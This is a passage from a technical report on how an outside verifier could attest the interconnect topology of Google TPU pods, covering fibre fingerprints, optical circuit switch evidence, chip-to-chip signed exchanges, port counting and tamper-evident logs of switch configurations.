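
The most direct solution is for an inspector to trace every fibre once and put tamper-evident seals on the connectors. On later visits, the inspector would only need to check the seals. But if fibres fail as often as Google reports for a pod's inter-chip cables in general, a v4 pod would have a failed fibre about every three days. Technicians would regularly have to break seals to make repairs, and someone trusted would have to replace the seals.

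A *reflectometer*, which sends light into a fibre and measures what comes back, could reduce the work. Connectors reflect light strongly, so the measurement shows the fibre's length and where its joints are. It would reveal many changes, but probably not a swap between two fibres of the same length from the same pre-made bundle.

The instrument can tell such fibres apart by measuring the much weaker reflections from the glass itself. When a manufacturer draws a fibre, tiny random variations in the glass become fixed along its length. Each one scatters a little light backwards (Rayleigh backscattering), and the resulting pattern works as a fingerprint. No known process can make a second fibre with the same pattern. *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes that network operators record every fibre's fingerprint at installation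 and check it periodically from the switch ports. The paper adds that inserting a device such as a splitter would change the pattern, which is also relevant to detecting network taps.

An OCS might make these checks fairly easy. A verifier could connect a reflectometer to one of Palomar's spare ports on each side, and the switch could steer its beam to every fibre in turn. Nadimi Goki and colleagues assume a measurement time of half a second. At that speed, checking the 128 fibres on one switch would take about a minute, plus the time to move the mirrors. The check would also test the switch, because a beam steered to the wrong port would return the wrong fingerprint.

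This arrangement does not appear in the published work on Palomar or on fibre fingerprints, and it has some difficulties. Each check would interrupt the link on that port, so checks would be best done between jobs. The light would also cross the switch twice, losing up to about 2 decibels each way, and reflections from the lenses might interfere with the measurement.

### How well fibre fingerprints work

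The experiments are encouraging, but their conditions were quite different from those in a TPU pod. *An Optical-Fiber-Based Key for Remote Authentication of Users and Optical Fiber Lines* (Smirnov, Yarovikov and colleagues, 2023) describes tests with a commercial reflectometer on two 400-metre sections of a 50-kilometre spool of standard telecommunications fibre, about 20 kilometres from the instrument. Repeated measurements of the same section had a correlation of at least 0.93, while measurements of different sections had a correlation of at most 0.26. When one section was measured again a week later, the correlation was still above 0.80. The paper attributes the decline to the instrument's laser.

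They also tested 104 different one-kilometre sections, measuring the distance between patterns. The distance averaged 0.11 between repeated measurements of the same section and 0.44 between different sections, with very little overlap, so a threshold of 0.25 would sort nearly all the comparisons correctly.

Fibres in a data centre are much shorter. The longest in Google's Apollo network are several hundred metres, and those inside a pod are presumably shorter. Smirnov and colleagues, whose instrument sends pulses of light, found that a section should be at least about ten times as long as the pulse. A 500-nanosecond pulse is 100 metres long in glass, so it suits sections of a kilometre. A 50-metre fibre would need a pulse of about 25 nanoseconds, much shorter than any they tried, and that pulse would return less light.

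*Optical frequency domain reflectometry* suits short fibres better. It sweeps a laser through a range of wavelengths instead of sending pulses, and it can distinguish details smaller than a millimetre, though only over a kilometre or two. *Unclonable Optical Fiber Identification Based on Rayleigh Backscattering Signatures* (Du, 2017) used Rayleigh patterns to identify fibres and found that the method survived high temperatures. Nadimi Goki and colleagues tested paths made from two joined fibres and found that 26 centimetres of each fibre was enough to identify a path. Their system recognised all 200 genuine paths and rejected 25 fakes, but the fakes were random patterns that nobody had designed to pass.

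The same group's most impressive figures come from simulations. For a half-metre fibre, two noisy readings of the same fibre differed in about 144 of 4,096 bits, while readings of different fibres differed in about 1,994, close to the half expected by chance. The group calculates a misidentification probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰, assuming that errors affect each bit independently. But a change in temperature would affect a whole stretch of fibre at once, so the real misidentification rate could be far higher.

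Temperature and strain change the pattern, which is why some engineers use fibres as thermometers, as *Advancing Measurement Capabilities in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2025) describes. These changes stretch or compress the pattern without scrambling it, so software can in principle measure the distortion and correct for it before comparing patterns. Nadimi Goki and colleagues accordingly describe the fingerprint as robust to such changes, while Smirnov and colleagues leave the effect of external conditions to future work. A trial in a working data centre, with warm aisles and technicians moving the cables, would be more informative than another simulation.

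Joints between fibres add further uncertainty. Google's pods route fibres through patch panels, so one path can include several joined fibres. Nadimi Goki and colleagues note that research on predicting the fingerprint of a joined path from those of its parts is still preliminary. A verifier could avoid the problem by recording the complete path's fingerprint after installation and again after each repair.

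The verifier would also need to control the reflectometer. As the same paper points out, a digital record of a fibre's fingerprint can be copied even if the fibre itself cannot. The usual defence is to change the laser's sweep settings, since each setting produces a different pattern. In simulations reported in *Optical Systems Identification through Rayleigh Backscattering* (Nadimi Goki, Mulugeta and colleagues, 2023), changing the settings altered the pattern about twelve times as much as measurement noise did. This defence works against an outsider who does not know which setting to use, but it is much weaker against a prover who owns the fibre and can measure it at leisure.

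A match would show that the same fibre was still in the port. To learn what was at the other end, the instrument would have to detect something there. Many optical devices have a short built-in length of fibre, and Nadimi Goki and colleagues suggest using its fingerprint to identify the device. This might work for some transceivers, but a transceiver is a plug-in module that a technician can move to another board. Linking a transceiver to a chip needs evidence from the chips and their hosts.

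### Switches from other companies

A verifier may soon encounter many switches that Google did not design. According to Cignal AI's *Optical Circuit Switching Market 2Q26* (2026), sales of optical circuit switches used to be tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for laboratories and network monitoring. Google has spent well over $1 billion on them, and Cignal AI expects a market of several billion dollars in 2026.

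Some of the new switches may provide less evidence than Palomar. Lumentum's R300 also uses tilting mirrors and has 300 ports on each side. McLaughlin (2025), writing for Lumentum in *Optical Circuit Switches in AI Hyperscale Data Centers*, says the R300's mirrors do not need "closed loop" control. This gives the operator less to build and maintain, but a switch that sets its mirrors without checking them can report only the voltages it applied, which add little to the commanded port map. McLaughlin does not say whether the R300 has other sensors, and does not mention a device key, secure boot or signed telemetry.

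Others besides Google have also designed switches with cameras. Gong (2020) patented one in *Optical cross connects including mirror monitoring* that shines coloured light on two mirror arrays and uses colour cameras for feedback. Molex sells a switch with up to 544 ports on each side. Its *Optical Circuit Switch* advertises software that recalibrates the mirrors automatically, which implies some kind of measurement. Molex's *Optical Circuit Switching for AI Data Centers* argues that large systems need built-in tests and telemetry to validate optical paths, because a typical link can tolerate only about 4 to 6 decibels of loss.

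Unlike Palomar's published design, other switches can measure the light in each port. Polatis makes switches that move the fibre ends with piezoelectric actuators, which change shape under a voltage. *C-Level & Board*, an unsigned web page and a weak source, reports that every command to these switches produces a log entry with the time, port numbers and optical power. Output power that rises and falls with the input power is fairly good evidence of a working circuit.

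Such readings would be harder to interpret in a TPU pod. *Optical Switches* (2017) notes that an optical path works equally well in both directions, but power monitoring may depend on the light's direction. Google sends light both ways through each fibre, so a meter designed for one direction could miss half the traffic. A switch would need to measure the two directions separately.

Coherent's switch uses liquid crystals, so Palomar's camera method, which relies on tilting mirrors, would not carry over directly. Coherent's switch would have to report the electrical state of its liquid crystal cells or measure the light.

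Liu and colleagues classify several technologies by whether they keep their connections when they lose power. The last column below is an inference from how each technology works.

| Technology | Time to switch | Holds without power? | Best evidence of its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting mirrors | Milliseconds | No | Camera images, if it has cameras |
| Piezoelectric | Milliseconds | No | Power readings, if it has meters |
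| Robotic patch panel | Minutes per connection | Yes | The visible position of each plug |
| Wavelength routing | Nanoseconds | Yes | The settings of the lasers at the ends |

A Palomar cannot carry traffic while completely switched off, because its mirrors lose their positions and its circuits fail when it loses power. A robotic patch panel keeps every fibre connected without power, so its computer could be off for a month and the verifier could not tell from the gap in its reports whether the chips had been communicating.

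The robotic panel makes up for this in other ways. An inspector can look at the plugs directly, as with ordinary cabling. The robot also makes connections one at a time, and each takes minutes, so a large change would take hours. Occasional checks would therefore be much more informative than they are for a switch that can change in milliseconds.

Wavelength routing would be the most awkward design to attest. A passive optical part sends each colour of light to a different output, and the transceiver chooses the destination by tuning its laser. The passive part never changes, so it has no port map to sign, and all the evidence about connections would have to come from the transceivers. Liu and colleagues describe wavelength routing as a research technology, so a verifier is unlikely to encounter it in a large AI cluster yet.

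Common standards would make it easier to ask every manufacturer for the same evidence. In July 2025, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, started a subproject on optical circuit switching. Converge Digest reports that iPronics and Lumentum lead it and that participants include Google, Microsoft, Coherent and Polatis. Google is helping to define the subproject's software interfaces, which build on existing ones for network equipment: gNMI for settings and telemetry, gNOI for operating commands, gNSI for security functions such as credentials, and OpenConfig for the format of the data.

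These interfaces could let a verifier identify the device and receive its port map over an encrypted connection. That would stop a third party from altering the map in transit, but the switch's own software could still send a false one. Converge Digest does not mention attestation among the subproject's aims. A standard for attestation would need to specify a signed port map that records whether the switch observed each connection or only received a command to make it.

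## What TPUs and their hosts can prove about their neighbours

An optical circuit switch can report that port 12 is joined to port 87, but it cannot identify the chips connected to those ports. The chips would have to identify themselves, using keys that the operator cannot extract. Google has built parts of such a system, mostly to protect its customers' data, but has not published any way for one TPU to prove its identity to another over the link between them.

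### Keys in the host and in the chip

Google's servers carry a security chip called Titan, which gives each machine a cryptographic identity. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), Titan sits between the memory that stores a machine's startup code and the processors that run it. In a TPU pod, Titan can therefore help identify a host, the machine that controls four TPUs.

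Google Cloud also describes Caliptra, a root of trust built into the silicon of processors "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and signs the result with a hardware-protected key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the open-source design's home page, lists TPUs among its intended uses. Neither page says which TPU generations contain it.

Ironwood has some root of trust of its own. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, list an integrated controller that supports secure boot and secure debugging. They also list support for Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA), a standard for checking devices attached over PCIe, the usual connection between a host and an accelerator. Cameron (2022) describes the usual exchange of a nonce and a signature, backed by a certificate chain. Cameron (2026), in *PCI/CMA*, explains that the same session can supply keys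 for encrypting the PCIe link.

An Ironwood chip can therefore probably prove its identity to its own host. The slides include no equivalent for the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), a separate set of links. This is a little surprising, because one of Google Cloud's stated design principles is to trust no cable or fabric outside the chip package. Google may authenticate or encrypt ICI traffic without having said so. It is also not public whether an outsider could get a certificate for a TPU's key, or whether the ICI hardware could carry a signed challenge.

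### Attestation that stays inside Google

The most developed attestation for TPUs is in Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on data from people's phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" on which administrators cannot open a command line. The machines use factory-installed keys bound to Titan to attest their software, from the first changeable startup code to the operating system. Servers check each other's credentials before exchanging data.

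That is already a form of mutual authentication between servers, over encrypted network connections. It can show that two approved machines are talking to each other, but not whether an ICI link joins their chips.

A verifier also could not check the evidence independently. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 100-person-day review of the service by the security company NCC Group. A central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a signed, time-limited token, and the other servers check only that token. The review concludes that this strongly protects against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens.

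Stopping there is reasonable for a privacy service. But in topology attestation, Google may be the prover, in which case a token from Borg Prime is just another statement by the prover. Google publishes fingerprints of the service's application software and said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Google already offers something closer to independent checking on other hardware. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of one Google Cloud product can use Intel's attestation service instead of Google's to check the evidence. The announcement covers CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs but does not mention TPUs.

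Even with full access to the evidence, a verifier would face the problem that Google makes the TPUs, vouches for their keys and operates them in its own data centres. NVIDIA's customers mostly avoid this problem because, although NVIDIA makes its chips and vouches for their keys, another company usually operates them. An outsider would need some assurance about how the keys got into the TPUs, perhaps by observing that step at the factory.

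### A signed exchange over every link

Suppose that each TPU had a suitable key. A verifier could then check the links of a slice as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to every chip, through the hosts.
2. Each chip sends a fresh random number out of each of its six ICI ports.
3. The neighbour signs that number together with the verifier's nonce, its own identity and the number of the port on which the message arrived. It sends the answer back over the same link.
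4. Each chip checks the six answers and signs a report that lists the neighbour and port at the far end of each link.
5. The verifier accepts a link only if the reports from both ends agree.

This is a proposal based on ordinary authentication methods, and Google has not described anything like it. NVIDIA's procedure for eight GPUs can similarly compare interface identifiers from both ends of a link, but those links are fixed.

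The message must not travel further than one link. Every TPU contains a router that forwards packets for other chips, so an ordinary packet could reach a chip several hops away and come back with a valid signature. The exchange would need a type of message that the receiving chip answers but never forwards. The verifier would therefore need attestation of the firmware that enforces this rule, as well as of the key.

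Unlike the port maps and camera images, these reports would reveal a swap of two fibres, because the chips would report different neighbours. The verifier also would not need the operator's cabling database, because the reports identify the chips directly. Comparing the reports with the port maps would still be useful, since a disagreement would show that something was wrong with the cabling, the switches or the chips.

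A weaker version might work on existing machines, with the hosts signing instead of the chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* explains that a TPU can write directly into another TPU's memory but cannot read from it. One host could have its chip write a random number into a neighbour's memory, and the neighbour's host could read the number and sign it with a key tied to Titan. A 512-chip slice has 128 hosts, so the verifier would receive 128 reports. The evidence would depend on the hosts' software and, because these writes can also cross several links, on the chips' forwarding tables.

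### What Google's link tests establish

Google already tests links after rewiring. When it expands a data centre network, it moves traffic off the affected links and then changes the circuits. Urata and colleagues describe two tests that follow. A *cable audit* checks that packets get through, and a *bit-error-rate test* then measures the quality of the link, normally by sending a known pattern and counting the bits that arrive wrong. Inside a TPU pod, Google's software runs a preflight check and scans for each chip's neighbours.

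These tests show that a link works. An undeclared chip with a good transceiver would pass the bit-error test as easily as a declared one. The neighbour scan produces a map of the slice, but nothing in the published description suggests that the chips sign their responses.

Still, this would be a convenient moment for a signed exchange, because the links are not yet carrying a job and users already wait around 10 seconds for a new slice. Signing six short messages should take a chip well under a second. The operator would have to repeat the exchange after every change to the port map.

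### Counting the ports

Proving a link shows that two chips are connected. A verifier will often also want to know that a slice has no links to anything outside it. No chip can directly sign a statement about links that do not exist, but the verifier can infer their absence by counting.

A TPU in a 3D torus has six ICI ports, and each port holds one link. If a chip has proved a neighbour on all six, it has no port left for an undeclared neighbour. A slice of 512 chips has 512 × 6 = 3,072 ports. Each link uses two, so 1,536 proven links among those chips would use them all. The slice would then have no direct TPU-to-TPU link to any chip outside it.

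Makhija's count of the connections in an Ironwood rack shows how the 1,536 links divide in a slice of eight cubes:

| Type of link | Number | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Traces on circuit boards | 512 | Someone replaces or alters a board |
| Copper cables inside racks | 640 | A technician moves a cable |
| Fibres through the OCSes | 384 | The operator sends a command, or a technician moves a fibre |

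The same method could prove that an operator had split the slice in two. Each half would have 256 chips and 1,536 ports, so 768 proven links within one half would use all its ports and leave no ICI link to the other. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* describes Google's optically switched torus pods, from TPU v4 to TPU 8t, as built from 64-chip cubes, so the calculation should apply to those pods too. Some other TPUs have fewer links per chip and would need a separate calculation.

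If some links fail the check, the verifier can still put an upper limit on the connections it cannot account for. With *n* chips and *m* proven links among them, 6*n* − 2*m* ports remain unexplained. Suppose one of the 48 OCSes is out of service. It would normally carry eight of the slice's links, so 16 ports would have no proven neighbour. Each Ironwood link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, so those ports could in principle carry 1.6 terabytes per second out of the slice. That is too much to ignore, because Google trains models across pods over ordinary networks. The chips could rule out such traffic by disabling the 16 ports and signing a statement that they had done so.

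### What the count assumes

The argument works because an OCS joins ports one to one, so a port with a proven neighbour cannot also be connected to anything else. With a packet switch, chip A could prove that it can reach chip B and then send its next packet to chip C from the same port. The verifier would then need evidence about the switch's forwarding rules and everything else attached to the switch.

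ICI helps TPUs identify their neighbours because the routers are inside the TPUs, with no extra chips between them. But someone could insert a packet switch into a fibre path. If the switch passed challenges along faithfully, the TPUs at both ends would report a direct link, even though the switch could also send their packets elsewhere. The verifier would need to inspect the path or find the extra device some other way.

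The verifier must also be sure how many ports each chip has. Published figures for Ironwood are consistent with six, since six links at 100 gigabytes per second in each direction add up to the 1.2 terabytes per second that Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy give as the chip's total bandwidth to other chips. With six ports each, the four chips on a board have 24. The four links between them use eight, which leaves 16 for external connections, but Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's slides list 18 external connectors and do not explain the other two. These may have nothing to do with ICI, but an inspector would have to ask about them, because a rack has 16 boards and so 32 unexplained connectors.

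According to *Shiftfly*, a full pod of TPU 8i, the system for running models, uses only 35 of the 40 optical ports on each group of 32 chips. That leaves 180 unused ports across the 36 groups, and the verifier would need proof that each was disabled or unconnected.

Even a perfect count covers only ICI. Each Ironwood chip also has a PCIe connection to its host, and the host has a network card on the data centre network. In Makhija's slides, computation that spans several pods takes this route. This route is slower, since the PCIe connection carries roughly 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the six ICI links together carry 600. But a slice whose 3,072 ports were all accounted for could still be part of a much larger training run.

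### What timing adds

Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre. If a neighbour's reply arrives within 1,000 nanoseconds, the signal travelled for at most 500 nanoseconds each way, so the fibre is at most 100 metres long. A chip in another city could not reply that quickly, whatever equipment the operator used.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive faster than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the responder is near, but a slow reply proves very little about how far away it is. Even without added delay, a reply may be slow because Google's installations include coils of spare fibre, which can make the signal's path longer than the distance between racks.

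Computing a signature usually takes many microseconds, which would hide the travel time. A *distance-bounding protocol* avoids this problem by having the chips exchange random bits as quickly as the hardware allows before the neighbour signs a record of the whole exchange. A nearby impostor answering for a distant chip would have to guess each bit, so its chance of passing 64 rounds would be one in 2⁶⁴. The protocol would require hardware that replies without waiting for software, and Google has not said whether ICI has any.

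Timing could also help reveal an inserted packet switch. If the switch added 100 nanoseconds per pass, within the range Urata and colleagues estimate, the round trip would take 200 nanoseconds longer, as if the fibre were 20 metres longer. A verifier who had measured the fibre with a reflectometer would notice a mismatch that large. Smaller delays would be harder to interpret because the transceivers also add delay, up to about 100 nanoseconds under Google's design target. The best approach is probably to time each link when an inspector first approves it and look for later changes.

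The signature has to establish which chip answered, because delay does not identify it. Two TPUs on fibres of equal length would answer after almost the same delay, and a pod has thousands of identical chips within a fairly small area.

### A fingerprint made from delays

Alpay and Alpay show that some chips can be told apart by their internal delays. They consider a customer who rents a GPU and suspects that the provider has substituted a different one. The customer has no access to the chip's keys, so the method uses only an ordinary program.

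A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which reach its memory through an on-chip network. A program runs on one processor at a time and measures how long it takes to read from different memory regions. The result is a matrix with a row for each processor and a column for each region. Software summarizes the measurements and combines the summary's hash with hashes of the program and settings into a certificate. A verifier can check the certificate without having a GPU.

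The study tested five rented GPUs from three generations. On one, an RTX 5090 with 170 processors, it repeated the measurement 358 times during six hours of heavy use. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every resulting matrix had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. Using only the shape of each processor's delays, a classifier then matched all 358 processors on this GPU and an RTX PRO 6000 to the correct chip.

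That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two chips were different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay leave the task of telling apart two chips of the same model to earlier research. A verifier in a TPU pod would face that harder task, with thousands of chips of one model.

The paper's "topology" is the internal layout of one GPU package. On a B200, which is two joined pieces of silicon, the measurements split the 148 processors into two groups of 74. Reading memory attached to the other piece took 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, longer. Light takes about that long to cross three metres of fibre, but the signal never leaves the package. The certificate doesn't show which other GPUs are connected to the one under test.

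It does include a rough location, based on the time signals take to reach computers at known places. This method put the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. For a V100, with fewer computers nearby, the figure was 270 kilometres. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish racks.

The method also suits a customer better than a treaty verifier, because the customer runs the program, whereas a prover who controlled the machine could record a chip's delays and submit them later. Alpay and Alpay say the certificate is not tamper-proof and is meant for cooperative hosts. The method might also transfer poorly to TPUs, which have two large cores where a GPU has a hundred or more small ones, so a similar matrix would have far fewer rows.

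Measuring delays between chips might be more useful for topology. In a torus, the number of links between the two most distant chips is half the sum of the side lengths. For 512 chips, that is 12 links in an 8×8×8 slice and 20 in a 4×4×32 slice, so a matrix of delays between all pairs of chips should distinguish the two shapes. Nobody appears to have published such a test as a form of attestation. The test would check the shape of a slice without relying on the port maps, but any other eight cubes in the same arrangement would produce nearly the same matrix.

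## Keeping a trustworthy record of a topology that changes

A signed exchange between neighbouring TPUs shows how the chips are connected at that moment, but the operator may rewire the pod many times in the next hour. Computer scientists call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem, in which a system may change between the moment someone checks it and the moment someone relies on the result. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that an ordinary attestation report gives no information about the device before the check or between checks. An electricity meter attested once per billing period could run altered software for most of that period and still pass.

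Most research on this problem concerns the software of small embedded devices such as sensors. An optical switch's port map is also a small piece of state that can change and change back, so some of the same techniques should work for it.

### Devices that record their own history

One remedy is for the device to check itself between the verifier's visits. In *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017), a device measures its memory on a schedule and stores each result with the time and an authentication code made with a secret key. The verifier collects the results later. More frequent measurements leave less time for a change to come and go unrecorded, and more frequent collections let the verifier find out sooner. The device overwrites its oldest results, so if it measures itself every minute and has room for 1,440 results, the verifier must collect them at least once a day.

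The device can store the results in ordinary, unprotected memory. An altered result fails the authentication check and a deleted one leaves a gap in the schedule, so either is evidence that the device has been compromised. The clock must be protected, or a genuine measurement could have a false timestamp. Carpent and colleagues also suggest measuring at irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key so that other software cannot predict them. On a 1 GHz board with 10 megabytes of memory to check, sending stored results took 0.015 milliseconds, while taking a fresh measurement on request took 285.6 milliseconds.

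Scheduled measurements still leave gaps. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon estimate how much processor time it would take to close them on a small 8 MHz device, which needs 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 kilobytes. If malicious software could arrive, act and erase itself within a million cycles, the device would have to start each measurement less than a million cycles after the previous one ended. That would leave less than 22% of its processor time for its real work.

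Their own design, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects every write to the program memory. The circuit records the time of the write where software can read but not change it, and the next attestation report includes that time. The verifier can then tell what the memory contains and how long it has been that way. A second version needs no clock. After a change, it stores the first challenge from the verifier, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. The extra hardware was 1.4% of the processor's logic in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

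Both schemes assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, so a switch that used either would also need a tamper-evident enclosure.

### Groups of devices whose links change

Other researchers have designed attestation for groups of moving devices, such as drones, whose links come and go. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) has every device measure itself at the same time and compare the result with a list of approved software. Each device keeps a two-bit entry for every member of the group, marking that member as healthy, compromised or unknown. It broadcasts its entries to the devices in range and merges theirs with its own, so known results gradually replace unknown ones. The verifier can then ask any healthy device for all the entries. In simulations with 8,196 moving devices, 95% of them had results for 95% of the group in under 70 seconds.

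*Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems* (Kohnhäuser, 2019) describes a similar protocol, SALAD, in which devices that meet check each other's software and then swap the proofs they have gathered. Unlike the basic version of PADS, which gives every device the same attestation key, SALAD gives each device its own, so someone who broke into one device could forge a proof only for that device. SALAD is slower in sparse networks. For 3,000 devices with a range of 50 metres, spread over 25 square kilometres, Kohnhäuser found that the operator should wait about 20 minutes. The operator also cannot tell a compromised device that stays silent from one that is out of range.

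Neither protocol attests the links. Ambrosin and colleagues describe the network as a graph whose edges change over time, but their result has two bits for each device and none for the edges. SALAD's report lists the healthy devices without recording which of them were in contact. Applied to a TPU pod, either protocol would give the same result for one slice of 4,096 chips as for 64 separate cubes. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), which covers both, calls for new schemes that preserve privacy, scale to large networks and withstand physical attacks. A pod would need a scheme with all of these properties, as well as evidence about links.

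LISA, an older group protocol, is a partial exception. Carpent and colleagues mention that its fullest reports can include the topology, but the links must stay almost unchanged while it runs. This rules it out for drones, though it might suit a TPU slice, whose links normally stay the same for a whole job.

### Four possible records of a pod

A record of the state of all 48 switches in a v4 pod would fit in less than 2 kilobytes. Each switch matches 64 "+" faces to 64 "−" faces. There are 64! ways to do this, so recording one switch's state takes log₂(64!), or about 296 bits. Allowing for unconnected faces adds roughly 20 more.

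Completeness is much harder to establish, because the verifier needs to know that the record includes every configuration that mattered. The table compares four designs inferred from the attestation research and Google's published engineering. Nobody has built any of them for a TPU pod. All four also need evidence of which fibre is in which port.

| Design | What the verifier must trust | What it reveals about the operator's work | Repairs and spare cubes |
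|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on request | The switches' keys and sensors, and the secrecy of the timing | The slices running at that moment | The verifier asks again if a switch is down |
| Log of every port map | The keys, and that no mirror can move without an entry | The size, shape and timing of every job larger than a cube | Each change is an ordinary entry |
| Statement for each job | A protected record of when each circuit last changed | The size, shape and length of declared jobs | A restart on other cubes needs a new statement |
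| Standing limit | The control software, and that nothing can bypass it | Very little beyond the limit itself | Each group needs its own spares, or permission to borrow |

### Snapshots on request

The verifier sends a nonce at a random time, and all 48 switches sign their current port maps. Suppose the pod spends a fraction *f* of its time in an undeclared configuration. One snapshot misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent snapshots all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Over 90 days, this gives:

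| Share of time | Total time | 100 snapshots | 300 snapshots | One per hour (2,160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22 hours | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 hours | 10% | 26% | 88% |

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict a snapshot or change the wiring between the request and the reply. A one-second deadline for the reply would be much shorter than the roughly 10 seconds that Google's software took to set up a slice in 2023.

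The hidden schedule from ERASMUS would avoid the request. Switches could record their port maps at times known only to their protected hardware. The switches would have to share one schedule, because maps from different moments do not combine into a single graph. At an average of one snapshot per minute, a pod would produce about 2.6 megabytes a day. If snapshots were never more than two minutes apart, the record would include any configuration that lasted more than two minutes.

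### A log of every change

A *hash chain* makes it hard to rewrite a log without being detected. Each entry contains the time, the change to the port map, and a hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. A verifier who saves the newest hash each day can later check the whole log against it. At 40,000 changes a day and about 42 bytes per entry, a pod's log would take less than 2 megabytes a day, or around 150 megabytes in three months.

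The chain protects the entries in the log, but it cannot show that the log includes every change. To capture every change, the recorder has to sit where every command must pass, as RATA's circuit does. In a Palomar switch, a natural place would be the FPGA between the CPU and the high-voltage boards. Random camera snapshots could then test the log, because replaying the entries up to the time of a snapshot should produce the port map it shows. A mismatch would reveal a missing entry or a faulty mirror.

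The switch would also need to add an entry at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, so that the verifier could distinguish a period without changes from one when the recorder had stopped. A complete power cut is fairly harmless, since a Palomar's circuits fail without power. Restarting only the computer is more of a problem, because the mirrors might stay in position while nothing records them. If technicians replace the board that holds the key, a new chain begins, and the verifier needs an explanation for the gap between the old chain and the new one.

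If there are several verifiers, the operator could show each a different log. Publishing the newest hash where everyone can see it prevents this. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

A full log would be commercially sensitive because it would show when a large training run began, what shape its slice had and how often it failed. The operator could publish only the hashes and disclose individual entries when a verifier asks. It would need to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. A Palomar has only 18,496 possible port pairs, so anyone could otherwise hash them all and see which one matched.

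### A statement for each job

A narrower record would cover one job at a time. It would list the slice's chips and links and give evidence that none of the circuits changed during the job. RATA suggests a way to provide that evidence, in which each switch could keep a protected record of when each circuit last changed. The switch would have to record only changes of target, not the small voltage corrections that keep the mirrors aligned.

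The slice's circuits are spread over 48 switches, and the verifier must establish that they were all in place at once. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon solved a similar problem for groups of devices, where malicious software might move from one device to another between checks. If each device proves that its state has not changed since a given time, the whole group was in that state from the latest of those times to the earliest of the verifier's requests. A 512-chip slice of eight cubes has 384 optical circuits. If the last of them settled at 10:05 on Monday and the verifier sent its first request at 16:40 on Thursday, all 384 were in place between those times.

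The chips could provide similar evidence without relying on the switch. Zu and colleagues explain that Google's software opens a separate session on the inter-chip links for each job. If one end of a link goes down, the system brings down the other end too, and an interrupt alerts the software, which requests that the job be rescheduled. Turning a mirror away would cut off the light, so it should end the session. A chip could therefore sign a report identifying its neighbour and the time the session on that link began, which would show how long the link had lasted.

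The operator would issue a new statement each time a repair made a job restart on different cubes, so without further evidence a three-month run could look like dozens of short jobs. One solution would be to end each statement with a hash of the model's saved state and begin the next with the same hash. Google's planned standby cubes would take over while a job was running, so the statement for such a job would have to allow for recorded substitutions.

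A failed optical switch should be a smaller problem. Zu and colleagues report that 95% of jobs opt in to routing that works around a missing switch, but that generally fewer than 2% of running jobs use it at any time. The share using it rose during a planned upgrade of the switches, so a verifier should expect occasional bursts of incomplete statements.

Job statements cover only the jobs that the operator declares, so the verifier also needs to account for the remaining chips. A v4 pod has 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 chip-hours per day. The verifier could require job statements and idle records that add up to that total. Jobs smaller than a cube would need evidence from the chips, because they do not use the optical switches.

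### A standing limit

The operator could also prove that some connections never happen. Suppose an agreement allows a pod to run as two groups of 32 cubes, but never as one machine. Each switch could store which group each port belongs to, using 128 bits for 128 ports, and reject any command that would connect the two groups.

The verifier would then need evidence that each switch had run the approved software, with the approved limit, for the whole period, but it would not need the port maps. ERASMUS and RATA were designed to check that software has stayed the same. The operator could keep its jobs private and rewire each half as often as it liked.

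The limit has to cover every command path to the mirrors, including any calibration and maintenance modes. It also has to assign every cube to a group. If a spare cube could connect to both groups, packets could pass through it from one to the other, even though no circuit joined the groups directly. The limit depends on the cabling as well, because a moved fibre could put a cube in the wrong group.

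A single switch can block a connection between two groups without any other information, but it could not enforce a rule such as "no slice larger than 1,024 chips", because it handles circuits for only one axis of the torus. That rule would need trusted software with a view of all three axes, such as an attested version of Google's Pod Manager, and switches that accepted commands only from that software.

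Separate groups also make spares less useful. An Ironwood pod can keep 16 spare cubes for the other 128. If the pod were divided into two halves, each would have eight spares, and a half with many failures could not use the other's. The verifier could countersign a temporary change to the limit, but it would have to respond quickly because an idle slice is expensive.

### Does fast switching matter if training takes weeks?

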